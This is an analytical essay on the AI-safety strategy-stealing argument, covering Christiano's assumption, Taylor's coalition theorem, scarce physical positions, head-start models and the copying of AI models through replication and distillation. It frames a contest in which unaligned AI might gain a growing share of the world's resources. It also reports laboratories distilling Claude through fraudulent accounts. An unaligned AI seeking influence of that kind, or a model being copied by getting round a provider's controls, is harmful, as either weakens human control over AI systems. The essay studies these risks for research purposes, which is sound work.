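# Copyable Knowledge, Scarce Physical Positions and the Strategy-Stealing Argument

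## The strategy-stealing argument and the two kinds of goods

The strategy-stealing argument concerns competition between owners who have different goals but equally capable artificial intelligence. If one owner's AI finds a good way to gain wealth or power, another owner's AI can do the same and keep the proceeds. On this view, no set of goals gives its owner an advantage, so each owner should finish with roughly the share of the world they started with. The argument comes from AI safety research, where it bears on how much of the future humans would keep if they had to share it with AI systems with different goals.

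The strategy-stealing argument depends on copying. An owner can copy a business plan, a program or a scientific result for almost nothing, but nobody can copy the plot of land beside a power station. How far the argument holds therefore depends on which kind of good decides the contest.

The name comes from the mathematics of board games. In a game like noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves and an extra piece never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could then put a piece anywhere, pretend to be moving second, and use the same method. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such method exists. The AI version keeps the idea that you can use your opponent's method but drops nearly everything else, including the conditions that each square holds one piece and that moving first can only help. These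 conditions matter a good deal for scarce goods.

### Christiano's assumption

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the AI version its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals humans do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. We might hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources then go to things humans like. The worry is that a clever and single-minded AI might invest better than people do, and increase its share from 1% to 10% and then to most of the resources.

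The reply is that humans have AI as well. If we divide humans into 99 groups, each as rich as the unaligned AI and as good at acquiring influence, there are 100 parties and none has an advantage. Each should therefore expect to end up with a hundredth of the influence, which gives humans 99% in total.

This works only if each human group can do as well as the AI. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption: for any plan an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous plan that captures about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources or power whose use the holder can decide later. Money and computing power are examples. Flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips (the field's stock example of an alien goal)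 already knows.

The assumption looks close to obvious for ordinary money-making. Christiano writes that an aligned AI, one that serves its human owner's aims, can do everything the unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) restates the idea with a utilitarian who competes against a paperclip maximizer. The two behave identically until the end, when the maximizer builds paperclips and the utilitarian builds whatever a utilitarian thinks best.

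Copying other plans works less well. Someone might choose to work only with people who share their values. You can do the same, but you benefit equally only if your values are equally common, so a majority can successfully copy the plan from a minority but not the reverse. A parliament might also have obscure rules that happen to favour one set of values, and a manoeuvre that exploits those rules is useless to everybody else. Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption and offers it as a plausible default.

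The default rests on the view that the contest is over how to divide a total of more or less fixed size. The long-run outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes are possible. Christiano thinks present decisions, extinction aside, barely change which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Settling space faster would bring in more resources, but it would shift the schedule by only decades in a process that takes billions of years.

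The strategy-stealing assumption concerns only influence. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people, including Dai, slip from it to the stronger claim that the future will turn out acceptably if humans keep their share of influence. That claim needs its own defence, because people could keep 99% of everything and use it badly.

### Taylor's proof

Christiano takes the step with the 99 groups from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The setting is a game with $n$ players. Each player $i$ picks an action $a_i$, all at the same moment, without knowing some fact $x$ about the world, such as which resources will turn out to be valuable. Player $i$ then receives a share $s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of the prize. Two rules make this a unit-sum game: no share is negative, and the shares always add up to one,

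$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n) = 1.$$

Nothing the players do can enlarge the prize or destroy part of it. The game is also symmetric, which means that if any two players swap actions, they swap results, whoever they are.

A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that assigns actions to its members. Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to a coalition that contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, for some whole number $k$ above 1. The theorem guarantees that, given the policies of all the other players, the coalition has a policy that secures it at least $(k-1)/k$ of the expected shares, whatever $x$ is.

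When $k = 100$, the unaligned AI controls 1% of the players and humans control 99%. Suppose there are 1,000 players, so the AI controls 10 and humans control 990. The AI uses some policy $\pi$ for its ten players. The humans learn $\pi$, divide their players into 99 groups of ten, and have each group play $\pi$ with independent randomness.

Now 100 groups of ten are all playing the same policy. If the AI's group swaps places with any human group, the two groups swap results by symmetry. But both draw their actions from the same rule, so the swap makes no difference on average, and their expected shares must be equal. This holds for every human group, so all 100 groups expect the same share, $e$. The shares add up to one, hence $100e = 1$ and $e = 1/100$. The AI expects 1% and the humans 99%. These steps do not use the value of $x$, so the humans do not have to guess it correctly.

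If the majority is slightly larger than 99 times the minority, a few human players are left over, and they can do anything. Their shares cannot fall below zero, so the 100 equal groups together receive at most the whole prize, and the AI still gets no more than a hundredth of it.

The proof requires the humans to coordinate only in groups of ten that can share dice, as the AI's ten players can. They must know $\pi$, but not how the AI's dice will fall, and they must be able to carry out $\pi$ themselves. Taylor saw a difficulty with this last requirement, because in the real world the right action depends on such things as one's location.

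People often summarise the result as "everyone keeps their share", and that is too generous, in two respects.

A majority with 60% of the players is not guaranteed 60% of the payoff. Suppose five players each have one token and pick red or blue. Those who pick the more popular colour forfeit their tokens, which are divided equally among those who pick the other colour. Two of the players form a pair and pick one red and one blue. If the other three split two and one, three players lose their tokens and the two winners finish with 2.5 each. One winner belongs to the pair and one to the trio, so each side holds half the tokens. If the trio all pick the same colour, the pair's member who picked the other colour collects everything. The trio therefore gets at most half the tokens, because it can copy the pair only once and then has one member without a partner. Half is exactly what the theorem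 guarantees for $k = 2$, and no stronger guarantee is possible.

Second, a small player has no guarantee at all. For example, in a symmetric game, 100 players might each choose one of 100 actions, with the prize split equally among those who chose the most popular one. If 51 players form a coalition and all take the same randomly chosen action, each outsider has a 1% chance of matching it, so the other 49 together expect less than 1% of the prize. They could get their share by copying the coalition if they could see its choice, but everyone moves at once.

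Taylor's theorem, then, gives a guarantee only to a large majority facing a small minority. Anyone who applies the argument to a single saver with a millionth of the world's wealth, or to a country that has fallen behind, is relying on the looser idea that the contest is roughly fair and that methods spread. The theorem makes that idea somewhat more plausible but does not prove it.

### Goods that copy and goods that do not

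Economists asked whether methods spread, and whether having the method is enough, long before AI safety researchers did. The most useful vocabulary comes from growth theory, the study of why economies get richer. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use makes it unavailable to others, and non-rival if any number of people can use it at once. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry is a physical fact about the good, while excludability depends partly on technology and partly on law, since owners can exclude others with a fence, encryption or a patent.

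The two properties come apart in everyday life. A car is rival and easy to lock, as Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, points out, while a parking space at a shopping centre is just as rival but hard to keep to oneself. Software is non-rival, yet copy protection can shut people out of it. Advances in basic physics are non-rival and nobody can shut anyone out. AI has its own examples of all four combinations:

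| | Owner can exclude others | Owner can hardly exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | An AI chip in a locked data centre | Groundwater that several data centres pump for cooling, where nobody meters the wells |
| **Non-rival** | A training method that a laboratory keeps secret | The same training method after the laboratory publishes it |

The bottom row shows why it is useful to distinguish the two properties. Publishing the method moves it from one column to the other in an afternoon, but no decision can move the chip down a row.

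Theft also shows the difference. General Electric said its turbine blades cost more than $200 million to design, and in the late 1980s investigators looked into a firm that had used illicitly obtained drawings and metal formulas to make replacement blades. Romer remarks that this kind of theft is odd. General Electric still had its drawings and could keep making blades from them, whereas the theft of a turbine would have left it with one fewer turbine.

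Copying a method is cheap because the method does not depend on any particular object. Once somebody has paid the engineers, each further copy costs only as much as a photocopy or a download. Romer contrasts a design with a human skill such as the ability to add. The skill lives in a person, who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. AI changes this comparison. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that human expertise takes years to acquire and cannot be copied, whereas a firm can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing resources. Much expertise that was rival because it was in somebody's head becomes non-rival once a model can do the same work. This makes the strategy-stealing argument more plausible for the coming decades than it would have been for 1990.

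Computing resources still cost money, however. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats AI chips as both rival and excludable: a chip performs a finite number of operations per second, so capacity used by one party is unavailable to others, and whoever has the chip can deny access by unplugging it. Published data and algorithms have neither property, because once somebody has downloaded a paper, deleting the original doesn't remove their copy. The paper rates excludability as high for computing power, medium for trained models and low for algorithms.

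Romer has an example that shows how the two kinds of good work together. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers it makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need a second design. Write $A$ for the non-rival inputs, $X$ for the rival ones and $F(A, X)$ for output. Then for a given design

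$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda F(A, X),$$

so that doubling the factories and the workers doubles the output. If the firm doubles the engineering hours as well and gets a 30-megabyte drive out of them, it makes twice as many drives, each half as big again, and total storage triples.

Suppose everyone has the same design and owner $i$ holds a fraction $\sigma_i$ of the factories and workers. Substituting $\sigma_i$ for $\lambda$ in the equation gives that owner's output as $\sigma_i F(A, X)$, which is the same fraction of the total. This is the strategy-stealing argument in terms of production, since each owner's share of output equals their share of the rival inputs when knowledge is shared.

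Secrecy disrupts this temporarily. Suppose two firms own equal numbers of factories, but one has the 30-megabyte design and the other has the 20-megabyte design. The first makes 60% of the storage and the second makes 40%. Once the better design leaks, or the second firm's engineers work it out, both are back at 50%. Excludability delays copying, sometimes for long enough to matter, but the second firm could still have the better design without taking it away from the first.

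Rivalry is a different sort of obstacle. Two buildings cannot stand on the same plot, and a power line already running at capacity to supply one data centre cannot supply another. Everyone may know that the best move is to buy the site next to the substation, and an AI may have written out the whole plan, but a competitor who copies the plan cannot carry it out if somebody else has already bought the site. There may be another site nearby that is just as good, in which case the copy still works. The equation above assumes that there always is one, because it treats all units of $X$ as equal.

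### What the assumption is for

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. A reader's comment, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, attributes most of them to some goals making it intrinsically easier to gain influence. It is easier to build an AI for a goal that can be checked, to rally people around a simple creed, or to pursue a goal that doesn't depend on living humans, whom an enemy could kill or manipulate. The other failures include threats to destroy what the parties are competing for, recklessness, values that drift between generations, and owners who care about things besides the long-run future. None of the eleven is the simple case where someone else already occupies the position the copied plan requires.

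After listing eleven ways the assumption could fail, Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, with the failures examined as separate risks. Some researchers have read the same list and decided that the assumption is simply false. The disagreement is partly about what an approximation is for. A default with exceptions is useful if one knows roughly how large the exceptions are, and one can check this for scarce sites and machines.

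Christiano considers the first item on the list, AI that will not do what its owner wants, the most important. Solving that problem would make the strategy-stealing assumption matter more, because the assumption is the reason for believing that obedient AI is enough. Suppose an owner tells a faithful AI agent to acquire flexible influence and to keep the owner in charge of it. Under the assumption, the agent uses the best methods anyone has found, and the owner keeps their share of influence without having to understand those methods. Without the assumption, an equally loyal and capable agent may be unable to protect that share because others took the good sites three years earlier.

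Carlsmith distinguishes two handicaps that people tend to confuse. The first is the extra effort needed to get an AI to serve a given aim at all. The second comes from the content of the aim and would remain even if the first disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to keep humans in control of their societies. They describe several mechanisms, including competition for land, energy and raw materials. AI systems might win this competition even while the economy as a whole grows, leaving people unable to afford necessities. People disagree about whether faithful agents acting for ordinary savers would prevent that.

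Firms are already competing for some rival goods. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the cost of chips, memory, data-centre capacity and electricity favours firms that can pay for large projects out of their own funds or reserve scarce capacity years in advance. A smaller firm cannot reserve the same capacity, even if it has read about how these firms do it.

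## When scarcity breaks the argument and when it does not

A small firm that cannot reserve as much data-centre capacity as a giant is not a counterexample to the strategy-stealing argument. If the firm has 1% of the industry's money and gets 1% of the capacity, it has kept its share, which is all the argument requires.

The strategy-stealing argument can apply to physical resources as well as software, even though nobody can copy land. The 99% and the 1% in Christiano's example are already shares of rival things, such as land, machines and power plants. The humans don't need the AI's sites to match it, because they copy only what it does with them. If the AI discovers a cooling layout that doubles a data centre's output, the 99 human groups rearrange the pipes in their own data centres, and everyone's share stays the same.

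Scarcity therefore does not break the strategy-stealing argument as long as holdings are settled and similar. It starts to matter when some positions are unclaimed, or when an existing position turns out to be worth far more than its owner paid for it. In those cases, the contest itself determines who gets the position.

Noughts and crosses is a contest for scarce positions, with nine squares that nobody owns at the start. The original strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player cannot have a winning strategy, but it does not show that the two players finish level. In Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw, the same reasoning proves that the first player can always win. Taylor reaches equal shares only by assuming that all players move at once and have the same moves available.

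### Copying a plan from a different place

As Taylor saw, the weak point of the strategy-stealing argument is "the same moves", because how well a move works depends on where it is made. For example, a plan to build a solar farm that works well in a desert would work badly in a fjord.

Taylor suggests repairing the argument by treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan. The company in the desert may be following the rule "build whatever gives the cheapest power on the land you have". A competitor in the fjord that copies this rule builds a hydroelectric dam.

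This helps, but the competitor can see only the solar farm and has to guess the rule behind it. Taylor left open how anyone would infer such a rule from another party's behaviour. Capable AI should make the guessing easier, since good planners tend to be good at working out what a plan is for, but it doesn't remove the difference in land. If power from the best possible plant costs twice as much in the fjord as in the desert, a competitor in the fjord who copies the rule perfectly still pays double.

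### Five ways in which positions break the proof

Physical positions can break the proof's symmetry or its unit sum in at least five ways.

The most familiar case is a head start. Once an early owner claims an empty site, later arrivals can't make the same move, so symmetry fails. The unit sum still holds because claiming a site changes who owns it but not how many sites there are.

Whether the early owner will sell matters, though perhaps less than it seems. If the owner paid the full price and later sells at the full price, a latecomer with equal wealth has lost little except time. If the owner got the site for nothing, resale gives the latecomer access, but the early owner keeps the money. Latecomers do worst when the owner got the site for nothing and will not sell at any price.

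Christiano's assumption does not require anyone to wait and imitate, because the other party can think of a comparable plan independently. Some critics object that a copy always comes one move late, but this is too simple. Two equally fast gunfighters have equal chances in a duel if both know they are in one. A head start matters when one side begins before the other knows that they are competing, or before the other is able to compete.

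Sites of unequal quality need not break anything. If every site is empty and all owners have the same chance at the best one, the game is still symmetric: their expected shares are equal even though their results will differ. Symmetry fails when each player's place is fixed in advance. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma (2026)*, a paper on mathematical models of contests, has a compact way of writing this. Player $X$ commits resources $x$ to a contest, player $Y$ commits $y$, and $X$ has a home advantage $p$. Then $X$ wins if

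$$x + p \ge y.$$

Suppose $X$ has an advantage of $p = 3$ and both players commit 5. $X$ wins and $Y$ gets nothing, despite copying $X$ exactly. To win, $Y$ would have to commit more than 8. The paper's examples of such an advantage include political parties that already hold certain states and firms with loyal customers. One player still wins the whole prize, so the unit sum still holds.

Returns per unit that rise with the amount held are more dangerous, because they can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose two owners hold 60% and 40% of a resource, each earns in proportion to the square of its holding, and those earnings determine the next round's holdings. The ratio between them goes from 1.5 to 2.25, then to about 5 and then to about 26. In three rounds the larger owner goes from 60% to 96% without knowing anything the smaller one doesn't. Their shares still add up to one,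 but symmetry between the owners fails because the same move earns less per unit for the one who holds less.

Rising returns to scale hurt small owners, because a single saver with a millionth of the total cannot match the unaligned AI's size. A 99% majority can still form groups as large as the AI's, and each group earns the same rising returns as the AI, so Taylor's guarantee still holds for the majority.

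It is an open question whether leads in AI compound like this. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions and found two regimes. In one, forces such as the diffusion of technology erode the early lead. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. Profits that pay for more hardware can provide enough feedback, even without AI that improves itself. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that owners can deploy it reliably, so it is better evidence that both regimes are possible than of which one we are in.

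The holder of a scarce position can sometimes stop others from using positions they already own. Imagine 1,000 data-centre sites, each worth $10 million with electricity and $2 million without, and a single substation that can supply them. Whoever holds the substation can charge up to $8 million per site, which is $8 billion out of a total of $10 billion. Even if the site owners know how to run a substation, symmetry fails because only the holder can threaten to cut off the power. The unit sum holds as long as every site has power, but fails if the holder leaves some sites without it to weaken a competitor. The cost of a substitute limits what the holder can charge. If the site owners could build a second substation for $3 million per site, none of them would pay more than that.

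Finally, a contest can destroy part of what the parties are fighting over. Suppose ten firms want a permit worth $100 million, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of what all ten spend on lawyers and lobbyists. In the standard model of such contests, $n$ equal firms that want a prize of value $V$ each spend

$$c = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}.$$

With ten firms, each spends $9 million fighting for a $100 million permit, or $90 million in total. Each firm has a 10% chance of winning, worth $10 million, so it is $1 million better off on average. The game is symmetric and every firm does equally well, but it is not unit-sum, because spending on the fight reduces the total the firms share. In such a game, a 99% majority that copies the AI's behaviour still does 99 times as well as the AI, but the total they share could be very small.

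### Wei Dai's objection and the reply from negotiation

Wei Dai thinks this last failure undermines the argument even for parties who care only about outcomes, because neither the world nor technological races are zero-sum. One of Dai's worries is a race through space in which each party uses up resources to get ahead. The objection also applies more generally, and a small game shows how it works.

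Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one can win. A is fairly public-spirited, and values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can press a button, pass it to B or surrender. If A passes, B has the same three options. Whoever presses the button has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If both pass, a coin flip decides the winner.

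On B's turn, pressing is worth $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ to B and passing is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so B would press. A can foresee that B will press if A passes, which makes passing worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to A. Pressing is worth $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

A had the same button as B and had it first, but B still got everything. A could have copied B's recklessness, but it preferred defeat because it considered ruin worse than B's victory.

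The usual reply is that parties who foresee such waste can negotiate to avoid it. They all prefer a settlement to a fight that destroys the prize, and better technology may help them make credible commitments. People who take this view tend to think that once AI reliably does what its owners want, the long-run contest is close to unit-sum, with a few exceptions that one can examine individually.

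The reply seems right about the waste, since the ten firms could draw lots for the permit and save $90 million. But Dai's game already ends without waste, because nobody presses the button and no other result would make one player better off without hurting the other. The cautious player still ends up with nothing. Negotiation can restore the total value without restoring each player's share, and the strategy-stealing argument is about shares. How much this matters for a particular power site or orbit depends on whether anyone can credibly threaten to wreck it, and whether the others would mind losing it more than the one making the threat.

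### A thousand sites and a hundred owners

To judge the effect of a head start, suppose there are 1,000 equally good sites, free to whoever claims them, and 100 equal owners. Each owner can claim one site in the first month, two in the second, four in the third and so on, because the machines that prepare the claims also build more machines. If everyone starts together, each owner has seven sites after three months. Each then takes three of the remaining 300 and finishes with ten.

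If one owner starts five months early, it claims 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 sites before anyone else moves, leaving 969. The outcome then depends on what its lead consists of.

If the lead is in machines, the early owner can claim 32 sites in the sixth month, while each of the other 99 can claim one. Everybody's capacity keeps doubling, so these proportions never change. The early owner takes 32/131 of the remaining sites, about 237, and ends with about 268. For a lead of $L$ months, up to nine, its total is

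$$(2^L - 1) + \frac{2^L}{2^L + 99}\,(1001 - 2^L).$$

If the lead comes from a method, such as a program that finds and files claims faster, and the others copy it in month five, all 100 owners claim at the same rate from month six. They divide the remaining 969 sites equally, at about 9.7 each, and the early owner ends with about 41 in total.

So a five-month lead in machines multiplies the owner's share by about 27, while a five-month lead in a method that leaks multiplies it by about 4. Copying stops the lead from growing, but the owner keeps the 31 sites. If the method stays secret for eight months instead of five, its owner gets about 262 sites, nearly as many as with the five-month lead in machines. After ten months all the sites are taken, so it no longer matters whether the others can copy the method.

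Most of this comes from the doubling. If owners could claim only one site a month throughout, a five-month lead would leave the early owner with 15 sites instead of 10. For any real asset, the relevant comparison is between how long competitors need to copy a method and how long the good positions last.

The number of sites is fixed in every version, so the unit sum always holds and only symmetry fails. Symmetry still holds on average if each of the 100 owners is equally likely to be the early one, because each can then expect ten sites on average before anyone knows who it will be. A randomly assigned head start therefore makes the world more unequal without favouring any set of goals. The argument fails in the way that worries AI safety researchers only if owners with certain goals tend to start early, for example if growth maximizers move at once while human-centred owners stop to think.

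In a related case, Christiano considers unaligned AI that cares more about the long term than people do, and grants that this may give it a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replied that humans could lose much of the universe's potential value even from a one-time advantage. The example of the early owner with 41 sites shows how they can both be right, since the dynamics after month five are fair but the owner's gain is permanent.

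### Auctions and reserved shares

Free claiming is only one way to allocate sites, and other rules give different results. Suppose a government auctions all 1,000 sites before anyone starts, and the owners have equal budgets. Each owner can afford ten sites, regardless of whose machines would have been ready first. An owner whose only lead was a faster way to file claims then has no advantage.

An auction does less to offset a lead in wealth. Suppose the government holds it after five months, when the early owner is 32 times as rich as each of the others, and everyone spends all they have. The early owner has 32/131 of the money, so it buys about 244 sites, only 24 fewer than it would have claimed for free. It does have to pay for them, however, and if the government divides the proceeds equally among the 100 owners, the early owner loses its lead in money.

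A reserved share, by contrast, guarantees latecomers a minimum number of sites. Suppose the government keeps 500 sites for the other 99 owners. They compete for the open sites first because the reserved ones will still be available later.

| Rule | Lead in machines | Early owner's sites | Sites for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free claiming | 5 months | 268 | 7.4 |
| Free claiming | 10 months | 1,000 | 0 |
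| Auction when the others start | 5 months | 244 | 7.6 |
| Auction when the others start | 10 months | 912 | 0.9 |
| Half the sites reserved | 5 months | 146 | 8.6 |
| Half the sites reserved | 10 months | 500 | 5.1 |

The reserve is the only rule here that protects latecomers from a ten-month lead, but it is also the clumsiest, because someone has to decide how many sites to hold back and for whom, and the sites may stand idle for months. An auction puts sites to use sooner and preserves the shares of wealth that exist when it is held. The strategy-stealing argument requires no more than that, but preserving shares does little to help an owner who has already fallen behind.

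### What businesses gain by moving first

Business researchers distinguished the two kinds of lead long before anyone applied them to AI. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed the research on firms that pioneer a market and sorted their advantages into three groups. Technological leadership comes from patents, research and production experience. Preemption means acquiring scarce assets, such as physical resources and other inputs, before competitors do. The third group is the switching costs buyers face if they change to a later brand. The early owner with 41 sites used its technological leadership for preemption until the technology leaked.

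The evidence on leaks favours the strategy-stealing argument, at least by ordinary commercial standards. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite Edwin Mansfield's findings that detailed knowledge of new products and processes usually leaked within a year. Imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and they duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. Copying has also become faster. In a study of 46 major product innovations, the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations between 1967 and 1986.

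A year is a short time in the market for photocopiers. In the example above it is long enough for every site to go.

In his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010), Lieberman includes raw materials and geographical locations among the things a pioneering business can preempt, but he writes that doing so "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". Pioneers in general have a mixed record. They often end up with a larger share of the market. In money market funds, which are very easy to imitate, the first fund of a given type averaged 29% of the market, the second 19% and the third 6%. But one large study found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

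Some of this record overstates how well pioneers do, because those that fail early tend to drop out of the data. A historical study traced the pioneers in 36 product categories and found that 47% had failed. Lieberman now thinks that first movers on balance don't do well, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

The 1,000-site example leaves out the main reasons for this. Its early owner knows which sites are valuable, whereas real pioneers have to spend money finding out, and followers learn from their mistakes. The example also has a fixed list of sites, but in business new technology keeps opening up new positions and making old ones less valuable. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of European mobile-phone companies in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in both market share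 and profit when the third generation arrived. A head start in sites or machines should likewise last only until newcomers can open up positions as good as the old ones.

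## AI models and training methods

AI software is non-rival, so it ought to be the best case for the strategy-stealing argument. But to match a leading model, a competitor needs some mixture of published ideas, unpublished training methods, the model's weights and the hardware to run it, and some of these are much easier to copy than others.

Published ideas are free to read, but skilled people need time to make them work. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the AI research group Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. The team had only limited public information about AlphaFold 2, which is DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The essay compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others will put serious effort into doing it.

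Developers keep many training details secret, such as the exact mix of data and failed experiments. These details spread when researchers gossip or change jobs, and when outsiders reconstruct them from public hints. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for the French company Mistral brings knowledge along, but researchers also move the other way, and rich firms can pay more. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Companies also seem to learn only part of their rivals' methods. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply look up what works.

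A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them can skip both the research and the training. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for example, offers for download a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which takes a little over six hours to download at a gigabit per second. Someone who stole unpublished weights would also have the finished model, and the developer would still have its copy, as General Electric still had its drawings.

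Hardware is the exception, since nobody can download a chip.

### How DeepSeek reproduced a reasoning model

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. It was the first prominent reasoning model, meaning one that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the training process rewards successful attempts, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the size of the model, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it involved, but not the exact method.

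DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and published the model's weights and a paper on how it was trained. DeepSeek started from a model it already owned and relied heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

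DeepSeek worked out a rule from o1 as a product and a short description of it, without access to its weights, and then applied that rule to its own model and chips. Taylor had left open how anyone would infer a competitor's rule from its behaviour, and in this case a capable team did so in months.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and speculatively puts o1 at $4 \times 10^{25}$, which would mean the copy took a tenth of the computing power. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on the earlier GPT-4o and that the later training added little to the total. Neither number includes failed experiments, and Epoch thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

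R1 also matched o1 on tests before open-weight models became useful at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast it with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from 2026 that they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If they are right, a commercially equal copy of o1 took longer than the four months between o1 and R1.

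Copying R1 was even easier. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so a small model can learn only part of what a large one can do.

### Training on a competitor's outputs

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. They object when competitors do it, because a competitor can acquire abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

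Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, the kind of material OpenAI hid when it released o1.

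Other American companies have made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports that one party allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it works. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published its first report on its measures against distillation, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an opinion column on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

How much the copiers gain is harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude. About 4 billion were enough to distil R1, so the quantity was certainly large enough to matter. The essay offers a guess, based on patchy evidence, that distillation lets a laboratory reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power. It suggests that this probably does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage. These laboratories face a gap of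 roughly that size, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their developers had in mind than elsewhere, and a laboratory that wants strong reasoning still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Anthropic goes further and says that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends in significant part on what they extracted from American models. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it sells the product that the others are copying. DeepSeek's exchanges made up less than 1% of the total, so this campaign probably explains little of DeepSeek's progress. According to the DoNews column, Chinese developers released little of note for two months after American companies strengthened their defences, and many people took that as proof that these developers had depended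 on distillation. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored close to the best American models. The release is only weak evidence against such dependence, because Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences improved.

Distillation matters to the strategy-stealing argument because it helps followers more than leaders. A rich laboratory and DeepSeek can read each other's published papers equally easily, and if both use the same trick, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. But a leader has much less to gain from training on a weaker model's answers than a follower has from training on a stronger model's. Distillation can therefore give a follower a larger share than its hardware alone would.

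### How far open-weight models trail

The time lag between the best closed models, which customers can use only through a company's servers, and the best open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long copying takes. The estimate is rough because the developers of open-weight models also invent things themselves.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight models and the best models of any kind with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. To test for significance, Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It treats the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of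 the resamples, a threshold that favours the open-weight model.

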